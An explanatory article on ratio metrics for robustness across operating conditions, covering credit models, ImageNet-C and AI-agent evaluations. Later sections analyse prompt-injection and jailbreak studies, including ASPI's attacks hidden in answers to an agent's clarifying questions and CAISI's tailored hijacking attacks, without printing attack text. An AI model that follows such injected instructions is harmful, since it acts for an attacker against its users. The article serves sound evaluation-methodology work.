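# Ratio metrics for comparing robustness across operating conditions

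## What a ratio of performance drops measures

The robustness of a machine-learning system is how well it keeps performing when something disturbs its inputs. The disturbance may be hostile, as when a borrower alters a loan application so that a credit model rates it as safe, or accidental, as when fog blurs a car camera's view. Evaluators measure robustness by testing the system with and without the disturbance and noting how far performance falls.

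Most systems operate in more than one setting. A credit model runs in calm markets and in crises, and a camera works by day and by night. The same attack may do more damage in one setting than in the other, so some evaluators measure the performance drop in each and divide the second drop by the first. When the ratio is 2, they report that the second setting doubles the system's vulnerability, or "amplifies" it.

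### Four measurements, two drops

An operating condition, which some papers call a regime, is the set of circumstances in which evaluators test the system. The perturbation is the attack, noise or corruption that they apply in both conditions they are comparing. The drop in each condition is performance without the perturbation minus performance with it. The ratio divides the drop in the comparison condition, which the evaluators suspect is worse, by the drop in the reference condition, called the baseline drop.

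Take an invented case. A company tests a program that reads road signs from photographs. It has 1,000 photographs taken by day and 1,000 taken by night, and its perturbation is a fixed amount of digital noise added to every picture. The program reads these shares of the signs correctly:

| Condition | Without noise | With noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day (reference) | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
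| Night (comparison) | 92% | 80% | 12 points |

The amplification ratio is 12 / 5 = 2.4. The difference in drops is 12 − 5 = 7 percentage points. Without amplification, the ratio would be 1 and the difference 0. As long as the baseline drop is positive, the ratio is above 1 exactly when the difference is above 0.

The program is also slightly less accurate at night on clean pictures, 92% against 95%. Neither measure includes that gap, because each drop is measured from the clean score in its own condition. A program that read only 70% of clean signs and 65% of noisy ones at night would be far less useful after dark, but its amplification ratio would still be exactly 1. The ratio compares only the accuracy lost to the perturbation, so a reader who wants to know how well the system works at night has to look at the four original numbers.

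It also matters which condition goes underneath. With night as the reference condition the same data give 5 / 12, or about 0.42.

### Scoring the system

The sign reader's score was accuracy, the share of correct answers. Two other scores are common in this kind of work. The first, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), suits models that rank cases by risk. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case (say, a loan that ended in default) higher than a randomly chosen negative one (a loan that the borrower repaid). A model that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every positive case above every negative case has an AUROC of 1.

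Suppose a model gives risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two borrowers who defaulted, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three who repaid. Of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, the model ranks five correctly (all but 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if an attack halved all five, it would stay at 0.83 and the drop would be zero. But a lender who turns down every loan scored above 0.6 would reject the first defaulter before the attack and approve her after it. Two evaluators who run the same attack on the same model can therefore find different drops, and different ratios, because one counts wrong decisions and the other counts wrong orderings.

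The second score is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate depends on how success is defined. *HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on teams of AI agents, counts an attempt as successful only if its log shows that the malicious change took effect, the agents completed the task with a proper response, and no safety check or defence blocked it. A higher rate means worse robustness, and under a definition like this one the rate is zero when nobody attacks. It can therefore replace the performance drop without any subtraction, and an amplification ratio is one condition's attack success rate divided by the other's.

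### How sure the numbers are

Each of the four measurements would come out slightly differently if the evaluators repeated it, partly because the test cases would differ. Another thousand daytime photographs would contain easier or harder signs. The standard error measures this variation as the standard deviation of the estimate over many repetitions. For a share p of n independent test cases, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is about 0.7 percentage points for 95% of 1,000 photographs.

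A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repetitions. Here it is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives roughly 93.6% to 96.4% for the sign reader's clean daytime accuracy. The amplification ratio of 2.4 combines four such estimates, so it is much less certain than any one of them.

The other reason is chance inside the procedure. A neural network's training starts from random values and uses the training data in random order, some attacks begin from a random point, and language models pick their words partly at random. A run is one complete repetition of training, attack or evaluation, and a seed is the number that fixes the random choices in it. Evaluators fix seeds because a second run with the same seed, software and hardware should normally reproduce the first. But a reproducible result can still be unusual,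 and only runs with other seeds show how much it would change.

### The risk amplification factor

Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, applied the ratio to models that predict loan defaults and gave it a name, the risk amplification factor (RAF). The two conditions are calm and stressed markets, which Baviskar tells apart by the VIX, an index of the volatility that traders expect in the US stock market. The perturbation is an attack that nudges the details of each loan, within a set limit, in the direction that most misleads the model. With drops measured in AUROC, the definition is:

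RAF = (AUROC drop in stressed markets) / (AUROC drop in calm markets)

Baviskar interprets a ratio near 1 as meaning that vulnerability does not depend on market conditions, and treats this as the null hypothesis. A ratio above 1 means that stress amplifies vulnerability. A ratio below 1 means that the model is more vulnerable in calm markets, which Baviskar calls unlikely. The paper reports a ratio of 1.97, meaning that an attack lowers AUROC nearly twice as much in stressed markets as in calm ones.

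These readings hold only if both drops are positive, a condition the paper does not state. Perturbations sometimes improve accuracy slightly by chance. If the noise had raised the sign reader's daytime accuracy by one point, the baseline drop would be −1 and the ratio 12 / −1 = −12. Because that is below 1, the list of readings would classify the program as more vulnerable by day, even though the noise lowered accuracy only at night. If the noise had raised accuracy in both conditions, the ratio would be positive again, but a value above 1 would mean that accuracy rose more at night. Interpreting the ratio therefore requires checking the signs of both drops first. The label "unlikely" for values below 1 reflects what Baviskar expected to find, and nothing in the formula makes such values rarer than those above 1.

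An amplification ratio can use metrics other than AUROC. The same paper defines a second ratio from the false negative rate, the share of actual defaulters whom the model classifies as safe at a given cut-off. The attack raises this rate in both markets, and Baviskar divides the rise under stress by the rise in calm. A rise in an error rate is a drop in performance, so this is also an amplification ratio.

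### The same form in ImageNet-C

Researchers in computer vision were dividing one drop by another years earlier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a set of test pictures that they made by damaging the standard ImageNet photographs in 15 ways, among them noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Their Relative Corruption Error for one kind of damage is a ratio of two drops. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, write it with the brackets in full. If E₀ is a network's error rate on clean pictures and E₁ to E₅ are its error rates at the five severities, and if A₀ to A₅ are the same six rates for a baseline network, then:

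Relative Corruption Error = [(E₁ − E₀) + … + (E₅ − E₀)] / [(A₁ − A₀) + … + (A₅ − A₀)]

ImageNet-C uses AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the baseline. A value below 1 means the network loses less accuracy to the damage than AlexNet does.

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's result on the same kind of damage because some kinds are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more thoroughly than a change in brightness does. A plain average over the 15 kinds would mostly reflect the hardest, so they adjust for difficulty before averaging. They also subtract the clean error before dividing. Their simpler measure, the Corruption Error, skips this subtraction, so a network can do well on it merely by being more accurate in general.

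The two measures led to different conclusions about the same networks. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, error on clean pictures fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and the average Corruption Error fell from 100% (AlexNet's value by definition) to 76.7%, so by that measure networks had become more robust. But ResNet-50's average Relative Corruption Error was slightly worse than AlexNet's, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on damaged pictures because they made fewer mistakes on all pictures. This is probably the best argument for measuring drops in performance.

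The Relative Corruption Error and the RAF use the same arithmetic but differ in what changes between the numerator and the denominator. Hendrycks and Dietterich keep the images and corruptions the same and change the network, so their ratio ranks models. The RAF is meant to keep the system and the attack the same and change the market, so it ranks conditions. The separation is less clean in Baviskar's study, because each market has its own model, trained on its own loans. The calm-market drop in the RAF is half of the finding, whereas AlexNet is only a unit of measurement in the Relative Corruption Error, and its own fragility was not in question.

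### Other ratios with the same name

"Amplification" has become a popular word in research on AI agents, and two recent papers use it for ratios that answer other questions.

Rahman and colleagues built a financial assistant out of seven specialist agents, each a language model with its own role, such as checking fraud or assessing risk. They ran every query twice from the same starting state, once clean and once with some agents under attack, and scored how far each agent's output departed from its clean version. They call that departure harm. Their harm amplification is the harm summed over all agents that took part, divided by the harm summed over the attacked agents only. The attacked agents took part too, so the numerator contains the denominator:

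harm amplification = 1 + (harm at the other agents) / (harm at the attacked agents)

HARP's harm amplification cannot fall below 1 because harm scores are not negative. It equals 1 when the damage stays within the attacked agents, and any departure in another agent raises it. The RAF, by contrast, can fall on either side of 1, with values above it favoring one condition and values below it favoring the other. If agents word their answers differently from run to run even without an attack, that variation alone will push harm amplification above 1. One entry in the tables is nevertheless 0.993, probably because of rounding or inconsistent scoring, since one of the AI scorers gave the attacked agents 0.32 and the whole team 0.31.

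Harm amplification also depends on how many agents the attacker starts with. If six agents handle a transfer and all depart from their clean outputs by the same amount, harm amplification is 6 when one of them was attacked and 2 when three were. Rahman and colleagues found that, without any defence, it averaged 3.91 for attacks on a single specialist and 1.47 for attacks on several agents at once. They give the same explanation for the lower figure, that the local harm is large from the outset when several agents are attacked.

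One of their results shows that a ratio can improve while total harm stays the same. When the attack was on the agent that analyses stock prices, total harm was 0.55 both with and without a defence called IntegrityGuard, but harm amplification was 3.44 without the defence and 1.52 with it. The ratio fell because harm at the attacked agent rose from 0.16 to 0.36, so the fall is not evidence of better containment. The defence did cut the attack success rate from 44% to 6%, but the fall in the ratio is not evidence of that either. The tables give averages per query and no confidence intervals.

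*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of agents across 260 configurations of model, task and team structure. People often quote its error amplification figures of 17.2 for independent agents, which work separately and have their answers merged at the end, and 4.4 for centralized teams, in which one agent directs and checks the others. Because the paper has two different factors, these figures do not mean that the teams' error rates were 17 and 4 times as high as a single agent's.

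The task-level factor is the share of tasks that a team fails divided by the share that a single agent fails. A value of 1 means they fail equally often, and a value below 1 means the team fails less often. Kim and colleagues put the factor at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates allow a rough check. Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and independent teams on 37.0%, so their failure rates were 53.4% and 63.0%, which gives a ratio of 1.18. For centralized teams, which succeeded on 46.3% of tasks, the ratio is 1.01.

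The 17.2 for independent agents and the 4.4 for centralized teams are trace-level factors, which Kim and colleagues estimate by analysing the text that the agents produce as they work. They describe the factors as measuring how much extra computational work arises from coordination failures. The 95% confidence intervals are 14.3 to 20.1 for independent agents and 3.8 to 5.0 for centralized teams, so the two structures clearly differ on whatever the factor measures. It is harder to say what that is, because independent agents have the highest factor even though they do not coordinate at all and the paper's own error classification records 0% coordination failures for them. In a regression that also included the paper's other coordination measures, the factor had no detectable main effect on success (p = 0.658). A centralized team with an "error amplification" of 4.4 fails almost exactly as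 many tasks as one agent alone.

Neither factor involves a perturbation, such as an attack on the agents or corrupted inputs. There is no performance drop to divide, so an evaluator cannot use either number to tell whether a system is more vulnerable in one operating condition than in another.

### The appeal of a ratio

A ratio of performance drops has no unit, whether the drops are measured in percentage points or AUROC. It is easy to quote because "nearly doubled" fits into an abstract without explanation, whereas a difference in hundredths of AUROC needs a paragraph. It also seems to make systems comparable, since a factor of 2 for a credit model and a factor of 2 for a sign reader look like the same finding.

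The last of these attractions, comparability across systems, is the weakest. Division made networks comparable in ImageNet-C only because every network's drop was divided by the same AlexNet figures. An amplification ratio divides each system's drop by that system's own drop in the reference condition. Suppose a second sign reader loses 0.5 points to noise by day and 1.2 points by night. Its ratio is 2.4, the same as the first program's, but at night the noise causes it only 12 extra errors per 1,000 signs, compared with 120 for the first program. A ratio built on so small a baseline drop is also unstable.

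## Setting up the measurements so that only the condition differs

Evaluators have to keep everything else the same to conclude from an amplification ratio above 1 that the condition itself made the system more vulnerable. Often the model, the test items, the training data or the strength of the attack changes too, and the ratio then reflects the combined effect. Statisticians call this confounding. A larger sample does not remove it, because it only makes the estimate of the combined effect more precise.

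### The claim and the score

The claim determines what has to stay the same. "Darkness makes this sign reader more vulnerable to noise" is a claim about one program in two kinds of light. "The system we use at night is more vulnerable than the one we use by day" compares two products, which may differ in many ways. "An attacker who can keep trying will succeed more often at night" also depends on the number of attempts.

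Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail at this step. They liken such comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. In one of their examples, the inventors of a new jailbreak (an attack that gets a language model to comply with a request it should refuse) reported 89% success, against 31% for an older one. They took the most promising of 392 responses to each request for the new method, but a single response for the old one. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

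Both conditions need the same number of attempts, but the ratio still depends on that number. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time in the reference condition and 2% in the comparison condition, the ratio is 2 for one attempt and about 1.02 for 392, because both rates are then close to 100%. The ratio can also grow with more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models at 49 settings, which included different temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). Success on a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests that had almost no chance of success gained a small one, which adds up over 49 attempts. An evaluator comparing a low with a moderately high temperature could therefore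 report either no amplification or clear amplification from the same responses, depending on the number of attempts.

The method of scoring can differ between conditions as well. Evaluators of language models often rely on a judge, a person or program that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. If the true success rate is α, the judge recognizes a share t of the real successes, and it wrongly counts a share f of the failures, then on average:

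measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge makes different kinds of error on each system, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. If these were two conditions instead of two systems, the measured amplification ratio would be 1.3, although the true ratio is 1. Low rates make this distortion worse. Suppose the true rate is 1% in both conditions and the judge catches every real success, but wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes in the reference condition and 5% in the comparison condition. The measured ratio is then about 3. Evaluators can check for this problem by having people label a sample of responses from each condition and calculating the judge's errors separately for each.

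### One model or two

If evaluators test one fixed model in both conditions, a difference between the drops cannot come from a difference between models. Sometimes evaluators train a separate model for each condition, as Baviskar did for calm and stressed markets. The two drops in the ratio then come from different models as well as different test data.

Testing each model in both conditions separates the two. Suppose the company with the sign reader trains one program on daytime photographs and another on night photographs, and measures these drops in accuracy:

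| | Tested by day | Tested at night | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-trained program | 5 points | 6 points | 1.2 |
| Night-trained program | 10 points | 12 points | 1.2 |

A company that tested each program only in its own condition would divide 12 by 5 and report 2.4. Darkness accounts for a factor of only 1.2, because it raises either program's drop by a fifth. The other factor of 2 comes from the night-trained program, which is twice as fragile as the other even in daylight. If the company uses the night program at night, 2.4 correctly describes the difference between its two products, but it overstates the effect of darkness and would mislead an engineer choosing between better headlights and better training.

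### The same test items

Items differ in how easily an attack can change the result. If the night photographs happen to show smaller signs, that alone will make the night drop larger and the ratio too high. The best protection is a paired design, in which every item appears in both conditions.

Pairing also reduces random variation. The variance of the difference between two rates A and B is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B), and the covariance is usually positive for paired items because an item that is easy to attack in one condition tends to be easy in the other. For example, an attack might succeed on 10 of 100 tasks in the reference condition and on 20 in the comparison condition. If the 20 include all of the original 10, ten tasks changed from failure to success and none changed the other way. That is much stronger evidence of a difference between the conditions than the same totals from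 unrelated sets of tasks.

Sometimes the same item cannot be measured under both conditions. A loan made in a crisis, for example, cannot also be made in a calm year. Evaluators can then match loans on size, income and credit history, or weight them so that the two sets look alike, but neither method adjusts for differences the evaluators did not record. For photographs, they could darken the daytime pictures by computer. The pairs would then match exactly, but the night images would be simulated.

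Items bias the ratio if they do not test the claim, even when both conditions contain them. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found many that a model could answer without breaking any provider's rules, such as a question about subscription models on adult websites. An item like that counts as a successful attack in every condition. Suppose 30% of the items are of this kind, and the attack succeeds on 10% of the remaining items in one condition and 20% in the other. The measured rates are 37% and 44%, so a true ratio of 2 becomes about 1.2.

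### Training data and class balance

When each condition has its own model, the training sets should be equal in size. A crisis may last one year and the calm period around it ten, so a lender has far fewer stressed loans to learn from. A model trained on less data may depend more on accidental patterns that an attack can exploit, so a ratio above 1 could be an effect of sample size. To check this, evaluators can retrain the calm model on a random subset of the calm loans that is as large as the stressed set. If the ratio falls towards 1, the difference in training set size explained part of the gap between the two conditions.

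Using a single model does not remove the problem entirely. If 95% of a sign reader's training pictures were taken in daytime, its larger drop in accuracy at night may disappear once the engineers add night pictures. Differences in training can have effects this large. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), an image classifier given an extra, earlier stage of training kept 7.1 percentage points more accuracy under attack than a normally trained one, even though it faced the stronger attack.

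Class balance, the share of test cases in each category, affects some scores directly. For example, an attack might make a credit model miss an additional 20% of defaulters without affecting its results for borrowers who repay. If 10% of borrowers default in calm markets and 20% in stressed markets, accuracy drops by 2 points in calm markets and 4 in stressed ones. The ratio is then 2, even though the attack causes the model to miss the same additional share of defaulters in both. Reporting the drop separately for defaulters and repayers avoids this problem. So does using AUROC, which doesn't depend on the test set's class balance because it always compares one defaulter with one repayer. The training set's balance can still change the model, so evaluators should equalize that as well, or show that the ratio stays similar when they do.

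### Attacks of equal size and unequal strength

An attack on a numerical input usually has a budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. Numerically equal budgets can allow different changes if evaluators express them in standard deviations of each condition's own data. For example, a budget of 0.1 standard deviations might allow a change of $1,000 in a borrower's stated income in one market and $2,000 in the other.

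An equal budget also doesn't guarantee an equally strong attack. Most such attacks are searches that repeatedly alter the input in the direction given by the model's gradient (the slope of its error with respect to the input) and keep the most damaging version they find. A search that stops early or gets stuck underestimates the harm that the budget allows. If this happens in the reference condition, the baseline drop is too small and the ratio too high. For example, if the true drop is 10 points in both conditions but the search finds a drop of only 6 in the reference condition, the ratio is 10 / 6, or about 1.7, instead of 1. The same failure in the comparison condition would hide real amplification.

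Running the same code with the same settings does not rule this out. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) starts from the observation that harder images need more iterations, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) adds that the number needed differs substantially between defended models. So 50 iterations could be enough by day but too few at night. The attack's implementation matters too. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues scored attacks by how close they came to the best result any tested attack had found. One attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They say such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the loss function, which is the quantity the search tries to increase.

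One solution is to cap the attacker's effort. *AttackBench* (2024), for example, compared 102 attacks under the same maximum number of queries to the model. A cap suits claims about an attacker with limited resources, but for a claim about the most damage a perturbation can do, the search has to run in each condition until it stops finding more damaging perturbations, even if that takes longer in one condition.

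*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences, contains most of the necessary checks, and they need only be run in both conditions:

- **More iterations.** Doubling their number should not raise the success rate. On common image benchmarks, attacks that can use the model's gradient generally settle within 100 or 1,000 iterations, while those that can only query the model may need more than 100,000.
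- **Restarts.** The search should begin from several random points, and at least 10 have worked well in earlier studies.
- **A second attack.** It should work differently, for example without gradients. Some models give misleading gradients without being robust, so if the gradient-free attack succeeds where the gradient-based one failed, the first drop was too small.
- **Several budgets.** Success should rise with the budget and eventually reach 100%.

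More iterations are not a substitute for restarts. Running the attack for 100 steps lowered the pretrained classifier's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator who used 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts lowered it to 52.9%. He tested a subset of 1,000 images, for which the standard error is about 1.6 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Restarts can also give misleading results if the model behaves randomly. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes a classifier that adds random variation to its calculations and can refuse to classify an image. Even an unaltered image will probably be refused at least once if submitted often enough, and counting the worst of many attempts would record that refusal as damage from the attack. Evaluators of random systems should therefore select the altered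 input first and then score it on fresh runs.

The curve over several budgets also shows whether the ratio reflects the condition or only one setting of the attack. An attacker with no limit could turn every picture into something else and bring accuracy to zero in both conditions. Each drop would then equal the clean accuracy, so the ratio for the original sign reader would be 92 / 95, or 0.97, regardless of how much darkness matters at realistic noise levels.

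Attacks written in ordinary language have no strength setting like this, and their strength depends largely on the wording. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a simulated office, travel, messaging and banking environment. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time. Attacks that CAISI and British colleagues developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used during development. An evaluator who used the standard attack in one condition and a tailored one in the other would get a ratio above 7 even if the conditions were identical.

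### ASPI: attacks on an agent that asks a question

An AI agent that receives an incomplete request can ask the user for the missing detail. In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured whether asking makes the agent easier to hijack by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. They combined AgentDojo's user tasks and attacker goals into 728 scenarios, then made an incomplete version of each request by deleting one detail, such as the destination of a trip. Ten models went through the scenarios in eight conditions, four with the full request and four in which the agent first had to ask. The task, simulated environment, attacker's goal and scoring stayed the same across conditions, and each model was compared only with itself.

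The best-known result compares attacks during normal execution with attacks while the agent seeks clarification. The attack success rate rose from 1.8% to 34.0% for OpenAI's o3, from 2.2% to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 11.1% to 63.1% for Kimi K2.5. But this comparison changes both the agent's state and the channel that delivers the attack. During execution, the attack arrived in data that a tool returned, such as the text of an email. During clarification, it arrived in the answer to the agent's own question.

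Sehwag and colleagues also sent the attack through an ordinary tool while the agent was in the clarification state, so ASPI's results can be partly separated into two effects. The whole shift is the sum of the effect of the state, with the tool channel held fixed, and the effect of moving the attack from the tool to the answer. The table is in percentage points, and its third column is the first minus the second. The last column repeats the state comparison with attacks in the user's own messages.

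| Model | Whole shift | State, tool channel fixed | Move to the answer channel | State, user channel fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −20.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | +4.9 | +0.2 | +4.7 | −7.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | +12.0 | 0.0 | +12.0 | −8.6 |
| o3 | +31.3 | −1.2 | +32.5 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +22.9 | +2.3 | +20.6 | +6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +33.3 | +5.0 | +28.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | +18.8 | −7.8 | +26.6 | +24.5 |
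| Qwen3-32B | +25.2 | −2.5 | +27.7 | +25.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.2 | −16.1 | +26.3 | +11.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +46.3 | −4.6 | +50.9 | +3.6 |

When the attack stayed in the tool channel, only the two Gemini models became clearly more vulnerable after asking a question. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, and the attack worked less often on DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The estimate for Qwen3-32B is also negative, but its confidence interval includes zero. For nine of the ten models, most or all of the increase came when the attack moved to the answer channel. ASPI's subtitle, *Seeking Ambiguity Clarification Amplifies Prompt Injection Vulnerability in LLM Agents*, is accurate if it means that asking gives attackers another channel, but the data don't show that agents are generally more susceptible to the same attack after asking.

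Sehwag and colleagues suggest that models such as DeepSeek become more cautious during clarification. Another possible explanation is that they give up early and so do less of everything, including what the attacker wants. DeepSeek completed 80.1% of tasks in normal execution without an attack, but 59.1% of those in which it asked for clarification.

The user-channel results are hard to reconcile with a single state effect. DeepSeek was 16.1 points less vulnerable after asking when the attack came through a tool, but 11.7 points more vulnerable when it came from the user. Claude Opus 4.7 was almost unaffected in the tool channel and 20.1 points less vulnerable in the user channel. The user-channel comparison is also less tightly controlled. In execution, the attacker's goal was added to the end of the user's request, whereas in clarification a language model worked it into the user's answer,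 so the goal's position and probably its wording changed along with the state.

The same caution applies to the answer channel. Sehwag and colleagues describe the content of the attack as fixed, but a language model wrote each malicious answer to fit the agent's question. Better-fitting attacks could explain part of the large values in the third column, and CAISI's results show how much fit can matter. Adding another condition to ASPI can't settle this, because an agent receives an answer only after asking a question. Testing the tailored text through an ordinary tool would help.

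### Cases in which the agent did not ask

An agent that never asked a question could not receive a malicious answer, so Sehwag and colleagues excluded cases in which the agent went ahead without asking. When a model put its question in plain text instead of using the designated tool, they allowed one retry with an explicit instruction, and excluded the case if the model still failed. The share of scenarios that remained ranged from 54.0% for Kimi K2.5 to 81.0% for GPT-5.4.

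The familiar pairs of percentages apply this exclusion to only one side. The execution rates cover all 728 scenarios, while the clarification rates cover only those in which the agent asked. The paired differences in the table use the same scenarios on both sides, so subtracting them from the clarification rates gives the matched baselines. This raises o3's baseline from 1.8% to about 2.7%, which lowers its ratio from about 19 to about 13. Kimi K2.5's baseline rises from 11.1% to 16.8%. The published rates imply that the ordinary tool attack succeeded on only about 4% of the scenarios in which Kimi did not ask, so the excluded scenarios were already much harder to attack.

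For Claude Opus 4.7, the mismatch in scenarios reverses the direction of the change. Its published rates are 2.1% and 2.2%, a ratio just above 1, but on matched scenarios the rate fell by 0.9 points, a difference of about four scenarios.

Matching within each model does not make the models comparable, because each model is measured only on the scenarios in which it asked for clarification, and these differ between models. Sehwag and colleagues repeated the main comparison on the 68 scenarios in which all ten models had asked. Attacks on every model still succeeded more often during clarification, and the ranking of the models was almost the same as before (a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 means an identical order). This is good evidence that the ranking does not come from differences in when the models asked. But the 68 scenarios are only 9% of the total, and presumably those with the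 most obvious gaps. The check also still compared a tool attack during execution with a malicious answer during clarification, so it cannot separate the effect of the state from that of the channel.

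## Choosing between a ratio, a difference and an odds ratio

All four AI agents in the table below were easier to hijack through the answer to a question they had asked than through ordinary tool data. Which agent got worse by the most depends on whether the comparison uses a ratio, a difference or an odds ratio. The two attack success rates for each model come from Sehwag and colleagues' published results for ASPI, and the other columns are calculated from them.

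| Model | Execution | Clarification | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio | Ratio of attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% | 22.1 | +23.2 points | 28.9 | 0.77 |
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% | 18.9 | +32.2 points | 28.1 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% | 16.2 | +33.5 points | 24.7 | 0.66 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% | 5.7 | +52.0 points | 13.7 | 0.42 |

By the ratio, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the worst affected and Kimi K2.5 the least. By the difference, the order is exactly the opposite.

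The last column is also a ratio, but it is based on the attacks that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted 98.9% of attacks during execution and 75.7% during clarification, a ratio of 75.7 / 98.9 = 0.77. Kimi K2.5 went from 88.9% to 36.9%, a ratio of 0.42. A lower ratio is worse here, so Kimi is again the worst affected. Ratios can therefore give either ranking, depending on whether the evaluator counts successful or resisted attacks.

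The odds ratio avoids that problem. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a success rate of 34% has odds of 0.34 / 0.66, or 0.52. The odds ratio divides the odds in the comparison condition by the odds in the reference condition. Counting resisted attacks instead of successful ones inverts every entry, so 28.9 becomes 1 / 28.9, and the ranking stays the same. The odds ratio gives the same order here as the plain ratio, but the top two models are almost tied. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1.1% is eight attacks out of 728, and a ninth would have put o3 first.

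These are the unmatched rates. They also mix the effect of asking with the effect of a new channel, so they are useful here only for comparing measures.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Statisticians say that two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Noise and light interact if noise does more damage at night, and model and condition interact if asking a question hurts Kimi's performance more than o3's.

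Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example of an interaction that depends on the scale of measurement. On a 100 km drive, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The two increases are equal in kilometres per hour, so there is no interaction between the starting speed and the increase on that scale, but there is a large one in travel time.

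Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, had made the same point about psychological experiments, but Wagenmakers and colleagues found that experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of it 33 years later. Loftus imagined a memory experiment in which recall falls further between 5 and 20 seconds under one condition than under another, so a researcher would conclude that forgetting is faster in the first condition. But the researcher cares about the quality of the stored information, which recall measures only indirectly. Loftus drew four monotonic curves that could connect the two (more information always means better recall). With two of the curves, forgetting was still faster in the first condition. With the third it was equally fast in both, and with the fourth it was faster in the other condition.

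The same thing happens to performance drops. The original sign reader fell from 95% to 90% by day and from 92% to 80% at night. Compare it with a program that has the same daytime results but falls from 70% to 65% at night:

| Measure, night against day | Original program | Weaker night program |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in drops | +7 points | 0 |
| Amplification ratio | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| Ratio of drops, each divided by clean accuracy | 2.48 | 1.36 |
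| Ratio of growth in error rates | 1.25 | 0.58 |
| Ratio of odds ratios for an error | 1.36 | 0.60 |

For the weaker program, the same four measurements lead to three different conclusions. Noise lowers its accuracy by 5 points both by day and at night, so there is no amplification. As a share of accuracy without noise, that drop is larger at night (5 points out of 70) than by day (5 out of 95), so the effect of noise is worse at night. But noise doubles the error rate by day, from 5% to 10%, and raises it by only a sixth at night, from 30% to 35%, so by this measure the effect is worse by day.

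When the baseline drop is positive, the first two rows always agree on whether there is amplification, because both compare differences. Epidemiologists call a departure from equal differences an additive interaction, and a departure from equal ratios, as in the fourth row, a multiplicative interaction. An evaluator who reports an amplification ratio has therefore chosen the additive scale to judge whether there is amplification.

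*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) includes lung cancer data in which risk differences and risk ratios point in opposite directions. Among non-smokers, the risk was 11 in 10,000 without exposure to asbestos and 67 in 10,000 with it. Among smokers, it was 95 and 450. Asbestos thus added 56 cases per 10,000 non-smokers and 355 per 10,000 smokers, an amplification ratio of 6.3. But it multiplied the risk by 6.1 for non-smokers and by only 4.7 for smokers. Someone who could clear asbestos from a limited number of homes would prevent more cases by starting with smokers' homes, even though the risk ratio is higher for non-smokers.

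VanderWeele and Knol add that if both factors affect the outcome, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. For example, if accuracy is lower at night and noise reduces it by the same number of points day and night, the proportional drop is larger at night. An evaluator who is free to choose the scale after seeing the data can therefore nearly always report that one condition is more vulnerable.

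### Crossing lines

Loftus found that only crossover interactions remain under every monotonic change of scale. Suppose a third program has the same daytime results, but at night it reads 96% of clean signs and 80% of noisy ones. On a graph of its accuracy with and without noise, the night line starts above the day line and ends below it.

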